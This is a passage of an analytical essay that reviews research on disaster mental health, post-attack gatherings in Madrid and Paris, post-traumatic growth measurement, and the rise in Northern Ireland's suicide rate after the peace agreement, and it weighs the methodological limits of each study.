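### Mental illness in the years afterward

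Fritz's claim that disasters are good for mental health looks doubtful over a longer period. HealthDay (2026) describes a meta-analysis, led by Michel Dückers of the University of Groningen, of 71 studies covering more than 137,000 people and disasters in 23 countries. About 22 percent of survivors had a mental health problem. Estimates for particular problems included 30 percent for depression, 23 percent for post-traumatic stress and 21 percent for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Some of these are higher than the overall figure, presumably because different studies measured different problems.

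The percentages include people who would have been unwell anyway. In the Israeli survey taken about six weeks before the October 7 attack, 31 percent of respondents had probable depression. Researchers therefore cannot tell how much depression the disasters caused from a rate of 30 percent among survivors alone. They would also need to know how common depression was beforehand, or among similar people who escaped the disasters.

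Dückers and his colleagues also found that natural and human-made disasters had about the same effect on mental health after allowing for other risk factors. This is weak evidence against the idea that solidarity gives strong protection. If it did, we might expect natural disasters to do less harm, since they seem to divide people less often than toxic ones do, but the human-made disasters included terrorist attacks and mass shootings, which can also bring a community together.

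The timing of the problems is better evidence of lasting harm. They were most common in the first few months and then gradually declined, but increased again between nine and eighteen years after the disaster. Researchers may be more likely to return to the worst disasters after so long, which could explain part of the late increase.

Dückers thinks unmet health needs, new problems and a lack of support may add up over the years. He says survivors' relationships can also deteriorate, and the people around them may give them less recognition. If he is right, fading solidarity may contribute to later illness. A woman whose whole street helped her in the week after a flood may have nobody to turn to when she becomes depressed ten years later. Someone who prevented the flood would deprive her of that week of closeness, but might also spare her the depression.

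## Public gatherings after the Madrid and Paris attacks

Unlike a flood, which leaves neighbours with cellars to pump out and families to house, a terrorist attack leaves most of a country with nothing practical to do. Yet people often gather in huge numbers. On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Garcia and Rimé (2019), in *Collective Emotions and Social Resilience in the Digital Traces*, cite an estimate that a quarter of Spain's population joined the marches that followed. Four to five million people marched in France after the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in January 2015.

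In a disaster, people are usually together and doing useful work at the same time. These marches help to separate the two. If marchers became closer, useful work can't fully explain solidarity in bad times.

### Collective effervescence

Psychologists who study such crowds often start from collective effervescence, the heightened emotion people feel when they gather around a common object or act. Durkheim set out the idea in *The Elementary Forms of the Religious Life* (1912).

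Durkheim drew on other writers' reports of Aboriginal Australian ceremonies to describe a cycle. People spend much of the year in small groups, busy finding food. When they gather for a ceremony, each person's emotion stirs up the others' and comes back stronger. Their cries and gestures turn into songs and dances, because a crowd needs some order to express a common feeling. People feel that an outside force has carried them away. Durkheim thought the force was real, but that it was the group itself. Because a group is hard to picture, its members attach the feeling to an emblem, much as a soldier may die to recover a flag. The emblem reminds them of the feeling once they are home, but the feeling still weakens, and the group has to meet again to renew it.

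Durkheim saw the same thing in politics. On the night of 4 August 1789, members of the French National Assembly made sacrifices they had refused to make the day before, and the next day they were surprised at themselves. The revolutionaries' cult of Reason lasted only as long as the enthusiasm behind it.

If Durkheim was right, the people most caught up in a crowd's emotion should feel most attached to the group afterward, and that attachment should fade unless they meet again.

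### Marching and talking in Spain

Páez and Rimé, in *Collective emotional gatherings*, describe a study of 661 university students and their relatives, all adults, in five Spanish regions. Participants filled in questionnaires one, three and eight weeks after the Madrid bombing. In the first questionnaire, 52 percent said they had joined every demonstration they could, and 22 percent said they had joined none. Demonstrators were far more common in the study than in Spain as a whole.

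People who had taken a greater part in demonstrations reported stronger emotions. In the third week, they also reported more growth as a result of the attack. By the eighth week, demonstrators saw more hope and solidarity in Spanish society than they had in the first week, while other people's view had not changed.

The result for growth is weaker than it looks. The questionnaire counted greater political participation as growth, so people who had just marched would score higher even if nothing else about them had changed. This problem also affects Páez and Rimé's claim that growth is the main reason demonstrators later took a brighter view of society. Politics may also have contributed to that view. Spain held a general election three days after the bombing, and the governing party lost. Some of the demonstrators had been protesting against that government and were probably pleased.

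Talking about the attack had similar associations. Garcia and Rimé report that people who talked about it more at first later reported more social integration, growth and positive feelings. But someone with many friends has more people to talk to after a bombing and more support two months later, whether or not talking helps. By then, people had largely stopped discussing the attack.

Demonstrators may also have differed from other people before they marched. *Psychosocial correlates of participation in demonstrations after the march eleven terrorist attempt* (2005) reports a survey of 1,650 students and relatives one week after the bombing. People who took part more in demonstrations also identified more strongly with their nation, gave more help and placed more value on benevolence and security. Marching might strengthen such values, but values usually change slowly, so some of the difference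 probably existed before the marches.

A larger survey suggests that solidarity did not depend closely on fear. Conejero and Etxebarria (2007) questioned 1,807 people in seven regions for *The Impact of the Madrid Bombing on Personal Emotions*, many of them both one week and two months after the attack. Among those who answered twice, fear fell from 5.12 to 3.34 on a seven-point scale, while the solidarity they saw in Spanish society fell only from 3.70 to 3.54 on a five-point scale. Relative to how much people's answers varied, the fall in fear was about five times as large. If solidarity had needed fear, it should have dropped further. But the survey began after the bombing, so it can't rule out that solidarity fell little because it had hardly risen.

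### Words on Twitter after the Paris attacks

On 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. Garcia and Rimé used tweets to compare the same people before and after the attacks, which the Spanish researchers could not do. They analysed nearly 18 million tweets that 62,114 users in France posted between April 2015 and June 2016. For each day, they calculated how often users chose words from several lists. One list covered social life, with words such as "friend" and "discuss". Another contained "prosocial" words such as "caring" and "solidarity", and a third was based on the national motto of liberty, equality and fraternity.

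Words of anxiety rose most after the attacks, and words of anger rose least. All three solidarity lists (social, prosocial and motto words) peaked a day later. Garcia and Rimé estimated that 71 percent of one day's rise in social words carried over to the next, as did 65 percent of the rise in prosocial words. At 71 percent, a rise halves about every two days, and less than a tenth remains after a week. The estimate for the motto words was 89 percent, but it is too uncertain to show how long their rise lasted.

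Differences between users lasted longer. Garcia and Rimé compared people who used more emotional words than usual in the two weeks after the attacks with people who did not. Before the attacks, both groups used social words about equally often. Afterward, the emotional group used them more for months. It also used more prosocial and motto words, although the difference in motto words faded sooner. Over the next three months, these users mentioned the attacks less often than other people did, so they weren't simply still discussing them.

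The lasting differences were very small. Garcia and Rimé compared a fairly emotional user, at the 75th percentile, with a fairly unemotional one, at the 25th. After they adjusted for earlier writing habits, the emotional user scored about 0.04 higher on later social words and 0.025 higher on prosocial words. If the units are standard deviations, as they usually are in such analyses, these differences are too small for someone reading the two users' tweets to notice.

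Word counts are also weak evidence of what people did, since people can write about solidarity without helping anyone, or help without writing about it. Garcia and Rimé tested their list of prosocial words on accounts devoted to prosocial causes and found 156 percent more of those words there than in ordinary tweets. The list can therefore be used to detect the subject, but this doesn't show that ordinary users who wrote about caring were more likely to help. Some tweets did offer help, as when Parisians used the hashtag #PorteOuverte ("open door") to offer their homes to people who were afraid to travel or unable to. A count of those offers, and of how many people accepted them, would be better evidence of solidarity than word frequency.

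Users were also not randomly assigned to post emotional tweets. Garcia and Rimé adjusted for users' earlier writing, but they warn that this may not remove every difference. For instance, someone who fell in love that November might have started using more emotional and social words even without the attacks in Paris.

### Gatherings without danger

Durkheim thought effervescence could arise without danger. He argued that a common misfortune and a happy event both lead people to seek one another out, and that "communicating in sorrow is still communicating". Rites in response to threats such as drought were relatively rare in the reports he had read.

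Later research gives him some support. Páez and Rimé recount experiments by Wiltermuth and Heath in which people who had acted in time with others, for example while walking around a campus in groups of three, cooperated more in economic exercises immediately afterward, even though they were under no threat.

Páez and Rimé have themselves studied Belgian folk marches, in which townspeople in historic military uniforms escort religious processions for three days. Within 48 hours of the end, 93 marchers felt more relaxed and more socially integrated than 93 non-marchers of the same age and sex. Those who had felt most at one with the crowd scored highest. But the marchers train together all year, so they may have felt integrated long before the procession.

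In a study of Sunday mass, the sense of connection to something beyond oneself rose among churchgoers between the Thursday before mass and the Tuesday after it, but not among people who had spent Sunday on family meals or card games.

Zumeta, Castro-Abril and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Effervescence, Self-Transcendence, and Gender Differences in Social Well-Being*, studied the International Women's Day demonstrations of 8 March 2020. They surveyed 2,854 people in nine countries, of whom 1,271 had demonstrated and the rest had followed events through the media. Demonstrators reported greater well-being, more solidarity and a stronger intention to support women's rights, and emotion shared with the crowd statistically explained part of the difference. However, marching may not have caused these differences. People were surveyed only once, committed feminists were presumably more likely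 both to march and to feel solidarity with other women, and women, who scored higher than men, made up 94 percent of the demonstrators but only 76 percent of the others. The marches did not follow a sudden attack, although some participants may have experienced discrimination as a threat.

Páez and Rimé describe an experiment that provides the best evidence because they assigned participants at random. Some social work students made signs against prejudice toward immigrants and then demonstrated with them on campus, while others formed a control group. Between a week before the event and a week after it, the demonstrators came to think more highly of their group, feel more at one with it and see themselves as more like its other members. The control group did not change. Making the signs together may have contributed as much as the demonstration, but neither activity involved any danger.

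It is still unclear how much danger adds to the effects of a gathering. Páez and Rimé mostly report whether a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was, and the studies used different questions and delays. The Paris figures measure word use, so they can't be compared with scores for belonging. Spain's protest movement of May 2011, which opposed economic and social conditions, offers a rough comparison. People who had joined its events recalled more shared emotion than people who had attended some other mass meeting. A strong grievance may therefore make a gathering more intense even without an attack, though people who cared enough to join the movement may have been more easily moved.

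Danger may matter mainly because it gets people into the street. A Belgian march has several hundred participants, who prepare for it all year. Within days of the Madrid bombings, about a quarter of Spain's population had joined demonstrations, including many people who would never have joined the same festival or church. A protector who prevented such attacks would also prevent these rare gatherings, and other events might not bring the same people together.

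But rare occasions are a poor way to keep people close if the effects fade as quickly as Durkheim believed. Páez and Rimé note his view that major religions hold weekly services because the effects would otherwise disappear. They also studied 70 musicians and singers a week after a concert. The performers still believed more strongly that the world is just and benevolent, but they did not show the effects on anxiety and social integration seen in the folk marchers. A community can hold a service or a concert every week without having an enemy.

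### Hostility and conformity

Effervescence can also make people cruel. Durkheim wrote that it could turn the most harmless citizen into "either a hero or a butcher". He thought mourners' shared pain often becomes anger, which they tend to take out on a stranger, who isn't protected by their sympathy.

After the Madrid bombing, Conejero and Etxebarria asked people whether they were avoiding Muslims or Basques. Islamist militants had carried out the attack, but the government had first blamed the Basque separatist group ETA. People with stronger negative emotions were more likely to avoid both groups. Fear was the best emotional predictor of avoidance, and sadness was the best predictor of helping. Negative emotions explained only about 3 percent of the variation in avoidance and 1 percent in helping, but nothing in these results suggests that fear led Spaniards to help. Conejero and Etxebarria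 also cite American research in which anger after the attacks of 11 September 2001 predicted more hostility toward Arabs two months later.

The purpose of a gathering seems to affect whom people turn against. In the campus experiment, students who had demonstrated against prejudice came to see immigrants as less of a threat. A rally against immigrants might well have had the opposite effect.

Who attends may matter too. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, community courts called gacaca brought victims face to face with people accused of taking part. Páez and Rimé describe a study of 755 victims and prisoners, about half of whom attended a trial between two rounds of questions. The trials stirred painful emotions in the victims, but both victims and prisoners left with a better opinion of the other group. They also identified less strongly with their own group, which was probably a good thing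 in this case.

Durkheim also thought that groups press their members to share their grief, so a mourner may weep out of duty. Modern evidence of such pressure is mostly indirect. People who felt the most shared emotion at the Spanish protests of 2011 also agreed most with the movement's values, but they may have agreed before they arrived. Pressure to conform could distort the surveys too, since a Spaniard who had stayed at home in March 2004 might have been reluctant to say so a week later.

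Basques who identified strongly with their region reported slightly weaker negative emotions after the Madrid bombing, which Conejero and Etxebarria attribute to their weaker identification with Spain. Some may have felt obliged to join a display of national grief they only partly shared, though the survey did not measure this.

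## Whether people grow after trauma

Spaniards who marched after the Madrid bombing tended to say later that the attack had changed them for the better. People say the same after cancer, bereavement and assault, and psychologists call this kind of change post-traumatic growth. If it is real, danger may improve people in ways that outlast the emergency, and a protector who removed the danger would take away more than a few weeks of closeness. But people may believe they have grown when they haven't.

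### From shattered assumptions to a new view of life

Richard Tedeschi and Lawrence Calhoun, psychologists at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, developed the best-known theory of growth after trauma. In *The Foundations of Posttraumatic Growth*, Calhoun and Tedeschi (2006) compare a trauma to an earthquake. It can shatter assumptions most people take for granted, such as that their world is fairly safe and that they have some control over it. At first the survivor can't stop thinking about what happened, even when she wants to. As she talks or writes about it, her distress may ease, and she may give up goals she can no longer reach. Her thinking then becomes more deliberate. She works out what the event means for how she should live, and gradually rebuilds her view of life around it.

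According to this theory, people grow by struggling with the aftermath of a trauma rather than from the trauma itself, and they can grow while still in distress. The theory also suggests that a danger that never strikes will seldom produce growth, because it doesn't change people's assumptions. But a cancer diagnosis can shatter a patient's assumptions before she feels ill.

### What the questionnaire measures

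Tedeschi and Calhoun (1996), in *The Posttraumatic Growth Inventory*, introduced the questionnaire that most researchers use. It has 21 statements in five domains.

| Domain | Statements | Highest score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relating to others | 7 | 35 | "A sense of closeness with others" |
| New possibilities | 5 | 25 | "I developed new interests" |
| Personal strength | 4 | 20 | "A feeling of self-reliance" |
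| Appreciation of life | 3 | 15 | "Appreciating each day" |
| Spiritual change | 2 | 10 | "I have a stronger religious faith" |

People rate each statement from 0 (they did not experience the change as a result of their crisis) to 5 (they experienced it to a very great degree), so the total runs from 0 to 105.

None of the statements mentions purpose. Calhoun and Tedeschi associate a greater sense of purpose with spiritual change, but the two statements in that domain are about spiritual understanding and religious faith. An atheist who survived a flood and found a new cause to live for could score 0 on both. She might score points for a new path in life, but someone who had only changed jobs might score points for that too.

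All the statements describe improvements. A man whose friendships stayed the same after an accident and a man who lost all his friends would both score 0 for closeness, so the total can't show that a trauma did more harm than good.

In one of their first tests, Tedeschi and Calhoun asked students how they had changed over the past year, without mentioning a crisis. The 54 students who had been through a severe trauma that year averaged 83 points for growth, compared with 70 for the 63 students who had not. Students who had an ordinary year therefore reported most of the growth that the trauma group did. The trauma group scored higher in four domains, but the groups did not clearly differ in spiritual change.

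### How an unchanged person can report growth

Suppose Marta rates her sense of meaning at 5 out of 10 in January. A fire destroys her home in February, and in June she again answers 5, so the measured change is 5 − 5 = 0. A researcher then asks how much she has changed as a result of the fire. Marta now remembers that she was drifting in January and would rate her sense of meaning then at 2. She therefore sees a change of 5 − 2 = 3 and reports a great deal of growth. If she judges other areas of her life in the same way and gives each of the 21 statements a 4, she will score 84 out of 105.

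She may also be comparing June with March, when she was living in a hotel and her sense of meaning had fallen to 2. In that case her rise is real, but she has only recovered. Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann (2018), in *Does Growth Require Suffering?*, count a change as growth only if it takes people above their level before the event. They also cite an argument by Jayawickreme and Blackie that questions about growth are too demanding. To answer one, Marta has to judge how she is now, recall how she was in January, work out the difference, and decide how much of it the fire caused.

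### Students tested before and after a trauma

Researchers can't predict who will suffer a trauma, so they usually test a large group of students, wait, and test them again. In *Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?*, Frazier, Tennen and colleagues (2009) tested students twice, two months apart, and found 122 who had been through a traumatic event between the tests. Students who reported more growth on a questionnaire had generally not changed more on separate measures of the same qualities. They had also become more distressed, while students whose scores on the separate measures had improved had become less distressed. Reported growth was also higher among students who coped by looking for something good in a bad situation.

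Separate measures may miss what the growth questionnaire picks up, because they use different questions. *New findings suggest post-traumatic growth may often be illusory* (Jarrett, 2022) describes a study by Meghan Owenz and Blaine Fowers that avoided this problem. They recruited 599 students in relationships, 100 of whom broke up during the semester. At the start and near the end of the semester, all the students answered a version of the growth questionnaire that asked how they had felt over the past couple of weeks. The students who had broken up showed no improvement and did no better than the others. But on the usual version of the questionnaire, they said the break-up had changed them for the better.

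Poor memory like Marta's doesn't seem to be the main reason. Boals, Bedford and Callahan (2019), in *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth*, studied 64 students who experienced a trauma during a semester. At the end, the students rated themselves both as they were then and as they remembered being at the start. Their average rating fell slightly over the semester, from 95.6 to 91.0, and they remembered starting at 94.4. On average, then, they had a fairly accurate idea of how they had changed. Yet they scored 37.7 out of 105 on the usual growth questionnaire. Asking people what they gained from a crisis apparently leads them to report gains that they don't report when they compare their past and present selves.

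Boals and colleagues also measured the students' sense of meaning in life. The average score fell from 26.3 before the trauma to 25.7 after it, a drop small enough to be chance. Students who reported more growth had not gained more meaning than those who reported less.

These studies are the best evidence that reported growth is often not real, but they cover only a few months of students' lives, and someone whose assumptions have collapsed may need years to rebuild them. A break-up may also be too small an event to shatter anyone's assumptions, although Jarrett notes that the students' distress was similar to that of natural disaster survivors.

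### Good events and bad events

Mangelsdorf and colleagues combined 122 studies that tested people repeatedly, with 98,436 participants. They left out studies that only asked people how they thought they had changed. They also included good events, such as marriage or a new job, because people often say that those have changed them too.

About half the studies had tested people before the event. In these, self-esteem, relationships and mastery, a sense of being able to manage one's life, all rose over time, after good events as well as bad ones. Relationships got worse before they got better. For bad events such as illness, Mangelsdorf and colleagues estimated the change in relationships as

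−0.48 + 0.21 × ln(months since the event + 1),

where the unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores typically differ. On this estimate, relationships return to their earlier level after about nine months and then continue to improve, but more and more slowly. The first drop was much smaller after natural disasters, at about 0.10. That fits the closeness survivors describe, though very few studies covered disasters.

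Meaning and spirituality did not show reliable growth. The estimated trend in meaning was slightly downward, but the uncertainty was large enough that meaning may have risen modestly. Studies that began only after a bad event found weak evidence of a small increase in meaning, which could have been recovery rather than growth.

In these results, people who survived a danger did not, on average, score higher on meaning afterward than before, which counts against the claim that danger gives people meaning. They did gain in other ways, but so did people who had married or found work. There was no general sign that bad events did more for people than good ones, so a protector who prevented the bad events would still leave people with occasions to grow.

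However, only nine studies had measured meaning before the event. Four covered bad events, four mixed events, and one a good event (starting work). Most of the research on meaning concerned serious illness, which patients may face with their families but seldom with a whole town. The studies also compared people before and after an event, so they could miss a sense of purpose that lasted only as long as the danger. If a woman found purpose in a war and lost it when the war ended, a test a year later would show no change.

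The events may not have caused the other gains either. Some studies also followed people who had not been through the event, and in 23 of 30 comparisons the two groups did not differ significantly. Many people who became closer to their families after an illness might have done so anyway as they got older.

### Shared experience after the Polish floods

In *Gained social identification and sense of shared experience after flood exposure*, Skrodzka, Toruńczyk‐Ruiz and Wnuk (2026) studied growth after a danger that whole towns had faced. They surveyed 630 people in parts of Poland where the government had declared a disaster after floods in September 2024. They did this three months after the floods, and surveyed 315 of the same people again at seven months.

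Skrodzka and colleagues separated two feelings that often go together: identification with flood victims, a form of shared identity, and a sense that flood victims shared one's experiences, emotions and struggles. The second is close to common fate, although it concerns what people have already been through rather than what they expect to happen. Identification weakened between the two surveys, while the sense of shared experience held steady. People who felt more shared experience at three months reported more growth at seven months, but identification did not predict growth.

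This differs from the Chilean earthquake survey, in which identification connected common fate with helping. Shared identity may matter more for whether people help than for what they later make of the disaster. But the Polish survey measured identification with a single statement, which is usually less reliable than the four it used for shared experience, so the difference between the two may be smaller than it looks.

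Growth was highest among people whose towns had flooded in both 1997 and 2024 and had been hit hardest. They averaged 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 0.6 among people whose towns had escaped both floods. They were also more likely to have probable PTSD (52 percent compared with 26 percent). In this group, symptoms of post-traumatic stress clearly predicted later growth, but shared experience did not. Similarly, Frazier and colleagues found that students who reported more growth had become more distressed.

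The Polish growth scores measure perceived growth, and nobody had surveyed these people before the flood. Those who felt their neighbours had gone through the same thing may really have grown more, or they may have picked up a more hopeful story from them about what the flood did to everyone.

### Whether perceived growth is worth having

When Tedeschi and Calhoun introduced their questionnaire, they suggested that growth might be partly an illusion. In *The Foundations of Posttraumatic Growth* (an article that shares its title with their 2006 chapter), Calhoun and Tedeschi (2004) reply to critics who think it is. They point out that people who tend to give flattering answers about themselves do not score higher on growth, and that survivors who report growth usually report suffering too. Friends and relatives have also confirmed survivors' reports, but this is weaker evidence than it seems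 because they have often heard the survivor's own account of how she changed.

A better argument is that perceived growth can have real effects. Calhoun and Tedeschi discuss a surfer who drifted at sea for 18 hours and said soon after his rescue that his priorities had changed. He had not yet had time to act on them. But if he worked harder at his marriage and his wife responded, they might both come to see the accident as a turning point. His new outlook might fade if she did not respond.

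*Perceived posttraumatic growth after interpersonal trauma and subsequent well-being* (2022) gives this argument some support. The study surveyed 636 Colombian students who had suffered after someone hurt them, most often through verbal or emotional abuse. Those who reported more growth in the second of three surveys did better on 15 of 17 measures in the third, about three and a half months later. They had more meaning in life and a stronger sense of purpose, though they were not clearly happier or less lonely. The researchers adjusted for how the students were doing in the first survey, but not for what happened in the two months between the first and the second. A student might have made up with the person who hurt her during that time, which could explain both the growth she reported and why she felt better later.

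Even if the belief helps, that doesn't show that people need the trauma. The students may have benefited from finding a hopeful way to tell their life story, which people can also do after good events. *What makes a thriver?* makes a related argument against the critics, that reported growth can't be only a way of coping with pain because people also report it after happy experiences.

Defenders can also say that the studies were too short. Mangelsdorf and colleagues describe research by Kim and Cicchetti on 142 maltreated children. After four years the children's social behaviour was slightly worse than at the start, but after five and six years it had improved, and more than other children's had. A study that stopped at four years would have missed this. But the first test came after the maltreatment, so the later improvement may have been recovery rather than growth. The improvement was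 also in how the children got on with others, not in how much meaning they found in life.

Averages may hide real growth in some people. *Understanding Posttraumatic Growth Following Lifetime Trauma* (2026) reviews studies that sorted survivors into groups. Some reported a lot of growth, coped well and had little distress. Others reported growth while their distress stayed the same or got worse, and researchers have called this growth illusory. So an average change of zero in meaning could combine gains for some with losses for others. But Mangelsdorf and colleagues note that between 58 and 83 percent of people in studies of perceived growth say they have grown. If that many had really found more meaning, the average should have risen.

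Survivors who have grown don't necessarily think the growth was worth the suffering. Calhoun and Tedeschi quote Harold Kushner, a rabbi who became more sensitive and better at counselling people because of the life and death of his son Aaron. He said he would "give up all of those gains in a second" to have his son back. Some survivors say they would not undo what happened to them, but Calhoun and Tedeschi assume that most would choose as Kushner did.

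## Northern Ireland after the 1998 peace agreement

Most research on danger begins when the danger does, but in Northern Ireland a thirty-year danger largely ended, and everyone knew it. This is the closest thing to a real example of people knowing they are protected. If the danger had been giving people a sense of purpose, they should have missed it once the danger was gone.

The conflict known as the Troubles began in the late 1960s. Most Catholics wanted Northern Ireland to join the Republic of Ireland, while most Protestants wanted it to stay in the United Kingdom. Paramilitary groups on both sides, the police and the British army were involved in the violence. O'Neill and O'Connor count more than 3,500 deaths, 34,000 shootings and 14,000 bombings in *Suicide and suicide prevention in Northern Ireland*. About half of the deaths had occurred by 1976. The Provisional IRA, the largest republican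 paramilitary group, called a ceasefire in 1994, and in 1998 the Good Friday Agreement set up a government in which the two sides shared power.

The worst of the violence was over, but the danger did not end immediately. Tomlinson's 2007 review, *The Trouble with Suicide*, reports that more people said in 2001 than in 1997 that the conflict had affected their neighbourhoods, and paramilitary groups have continued to carry out "punishment" attacks.

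### The suicide figures and their revision

*War, peace and suicide* (Tomlinson, 2012), the best-known account of what happened next, covers forty years of suicide records. Tomlinson found that Northern Ireland's suicide rate rose to 10 per 100,000 by 1988, fell slightly over the next ten years, and then nearly doubled between 1998 and 2010. Men's and women's rates rose by similar proportions. Over the same period, suicide rates fell slightly in the Republic of Ireland, England, Scotland and Wales.

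| Year | Suicides per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| 1988 | 10 |
| 1998 | 8.6 |
| 2010 | 16 |
| 2016 (revised series) | 11.9 |
| 2021 (revised series) | 14.3 |
| 2023 (revised series) | 13.3 |
| 2024 (revised series) | 17.4 |

The fall between 2010 and 2016 is partly due to a change in how deaths were counted. Official UK suicide figures include deaths of "undetermined intent", in which nobody could establish whether the person meant to die. *Suicide Deaths*, a page from Northern Ireland's statistics agency (NISRA), explains that the yearly total dropped from 307 in 2018 to 197 in 2019 mainly because staff had begun to classify drug-related deaths more carefully. The agency then reviewed earlier cases, and its *Review of Suicide Statistics in Northern Ireland* (2022) reports that most of the deaths it had coded as undetermined were accidents. The Irish Times' *Review of deaths leads to decrease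 in recorded suicides in the North* (2022) reports that 467 deaths were reviewed and that Northern Ireland no longer had the highest suicide rate in the UK.

The original count for 2017 was 305. In the revised series, no year from 2015 to 2023 is above 237. The review did not cover deaths before 2015, so the 2010 rate of 16 may include drug deaths that staff would now call accidents. The 1998 rate may also include some, but probably fewer if undetermined drug deaths were already becoming more common in the 2000s. On these figures, the rate was about 55 percent higher in 2023 than in 1998, a large rise but well short of the doubling reported in headlines. NISRA advises caution in comparing the two series.

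An earlier jump is also misleading. Registered suicides rose from 146 in 2004 to 291 in 2006, after the government had merged seven coroners' districts into one service and registrations had fallen behind. A backlog shifts deaths into later years' counts. Three-year averages, which smooth out much of this effect, rose by 37 percent between 2002–04 and 2004–06.

The same caution applies to 2024, when registered suicides rose from 221 to 290. The Department of Health's *NISRA Suicide Statistics 2024* (2025), a letter from the chief medical officer, notes that officials count suicides in the year they register them, which may be well after the death. Three-year averages by year of death, given in the South Eastern Trust's *Summary of NISRA statistics*, rose more gently, from 206 in 2017 to 236 in 2023. Even so, Northern Ireland's recorded rate in 2024 was again higher than its neighbours', at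 17.4 per 100,000 people compared with 12.7 in Scotland and 11.4 in England and Wales (O'Hare, 2026, *Northern Ireland suicide rate prompts tracker call*).

In *The suicide of The Ceasefire Babies*, the journalist McKee (2017) compared the more than 3,600 people killed in the Troubles with the 3,709 who died by suicide in the sixteen years after the agreement. But 3,983 people had also died by suicide between 1965 and 1997, so the increase in suicides is a fairer measure of what changed. If the yearly count had stayed at its 1997 level of 138, about 2,200 people would have died by suicide in the sixteen years after the agreement. The increase is therefore roughly 1,500 deaths, some of which may have been accidental overdoses.

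### The argument that peace weakened people's bonds

Durkheim's theory offers a simple explanation. During the Troubles, people drew together because they felt they had to protect their families and neighbourhoods. When the threat receded, they had less reason to stay close, and suicide became more common. This argument appeared in a British Medical Journal article as early as 1998.

*The Trouble with Suicide* describes several studies that seem to support the idea that the conflict reduced suicide. David Lester found that between 1965 and 1997 suicide rates were higher in years with fewer conflict deaths, with a correlation of −0.51. McGowan and colleagues found correlations of −0.42 for men and −0.44 for women between 1966 and 1999. They thought the violence had driven Catholics and Protestants into separate, close-knit districts, which protected residents from suicide. Kelly and colleagues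 found that suicide among people under 30 was more common when the authorities charged fewer people with terrorist offences.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Conflict deaths were highest in the early 1970s and then declined, while suicide rose through the 1980s. Anything that increased over those years would also be negatively correlated with conflict deaths. Suicide rates in the Republic of Ireland more than doubled between 1960 and 1990 without a war there, although better recording accounts for some of that. Lester's and McGowan's data also end before or just after the peace agreement, so they cover little of the rise in suicide that people use them to explain.

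Much also depends on the start of the conflict, when recorded suicides halved in about four years. Tomlinson doubts that this fall was real. Between 1967 and 1972, recorded suicides from certain causes fell while accidental deaths from the same causes rose. State authority had broken down in parts of Belfast and Derry, and officials may have recorded some suicides as accidents because they could not investigate properly or because families did not want to talk to them. Tomlinson's evidence comes from only six yearly totals, but misclassification explains the fall about as well as a sudden increase in solidarity does.

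The best evidence for the Durkheimian view comes from Belfast. A map of suicide in the UK for 1991–97 shows a very low male rate in the city, although it was poor and had seen some of the worst violence. Between 1991–97 and 1998–2004, the constituency of Belfast North rose from 319th to 11th among more than 400 UK areas for male suicide, and Belfast West rose from 259th to 13th. If danger had kept people close, we would expect suicide to rise most where the danger had been greatest.

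But we would expect the same if the danger had done harm that took years to appear, because the people in those places had seen the most violence. We have to look at who died to tell the two explanations apart.

### The children of the 1970s

Suppose three people live on the same street in west Belfast. The first was 30 in 1972 and spent years helping to protect the neighbourhood. The second was 6 that year and saw soldiers and gunmen on the way to school. The third was born in 1990 and remembers very little of the conflict. The first has the most to lose if peace took away a purpose. The second is probably at greater risk of any lasting harm from the violence, because children may find violence harder to cope with than adults do.

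| Generation | If people lost a purpose | If danger did delayed harm | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly adults in the early 1970s | Large rise in suicide | Smaller rise | Rates fell among over-45s between 1991–97 and 1998–2004 |
| Children and teenagers in the 1970s | Rise | Largest rise | Steepest rise, and the highest male rates in 2010 |
| Born after the worst violence | Little change, unless society as a whole became less close | Little change | Little change by 2010 in the rate for people aged 15–24 |

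The records fit delayed harm better. Tomlinson found that in 2010 the rate was highest among men aged 35 to 44, at 41 per 100,000, followed by men aged 45 to 54. Both groups had been children or teenagers during most or all of the worst years, 1970 to 1977.

Middle-aged men also have the highest suicide rates in some countries without a recent war, such as Poland, so their high rate in Northern Ireland in 2010 proves little by itself. But the rise seems to have followed one generation as it aged. Around 2000, suicide was rising especially fast among men aged 25 to 34, and ten years later these men were in the group with the highest rate. Middle age alone doesn't explain why the rise began when they were so young.

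Among women, the increase was strongest at ages 45 to 54 and 55 to 64. The older group had been teenagers or young adults when the Troubles began, so the pattern for women is less clearly linked to childhood.

Surveys provide some direct evidence of harm. McKee reports a study led by the psychologist Siobhan O'Neill in which 3.8 percent of people with no experience of trauma had seriously considered suicide, compared with 10.5 percent of those with trauma unrelated to the conflict and 14.2 percent of those with conflict trauma. O'Neill and O'Connor note that people with conflict trauma were less likely to have attempted suicide than those with other traumas, but a survey can't include anyone who died. In another survey, from 2001, 34 percent of people whose lives the conflict had affected "a lot" were depressed, compared with 21 percent of all respondents. Depressed people may remember the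 conflict as worse than others do.

The cause of the suicides matters to anyone deciding whether to end a danger. If they came from lost purpose, they were a result of the peace, but if they came from the delayed harm of the war, an earlier peace would have prevented some of them.

### What delayed harm leaves unexplained

Tomlinson attributes only part of the rise in suicides to delayed harm. He argues that people who grew up with violence learned to direct aggression at others, and that some turned it on themselves once peace had made this unacceptable. He also mentions growing social isolation. In his view, peace contributed to the rise, but not mainly by depriving people of a purpose. No study seems to have measured whether people turned their aggression inward, so this part of his account is speculative. In *Trauma, the Troubles and Suicide in Northern Ireland*, O'Neill, Bunting and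 colleagues also describe the role of the Troubles in the later rise as a matter of speculation.

Some people probably did lose a purpose. In a study of 20 retired police officers, two wondered "what was it all for?" and were especially depressed that the agreement had released prisoners early. But they were complaining about the terms of the peace, and might have felt differently about a clear victory. Many children of the 1970s were old enough to join paramilitary groups or the police by the 1980s, so a man could have been harmed by the violence as a boy and later built his life around it. Age figures can't separate the effects of harm from those of lost purpose in people who experienced both.

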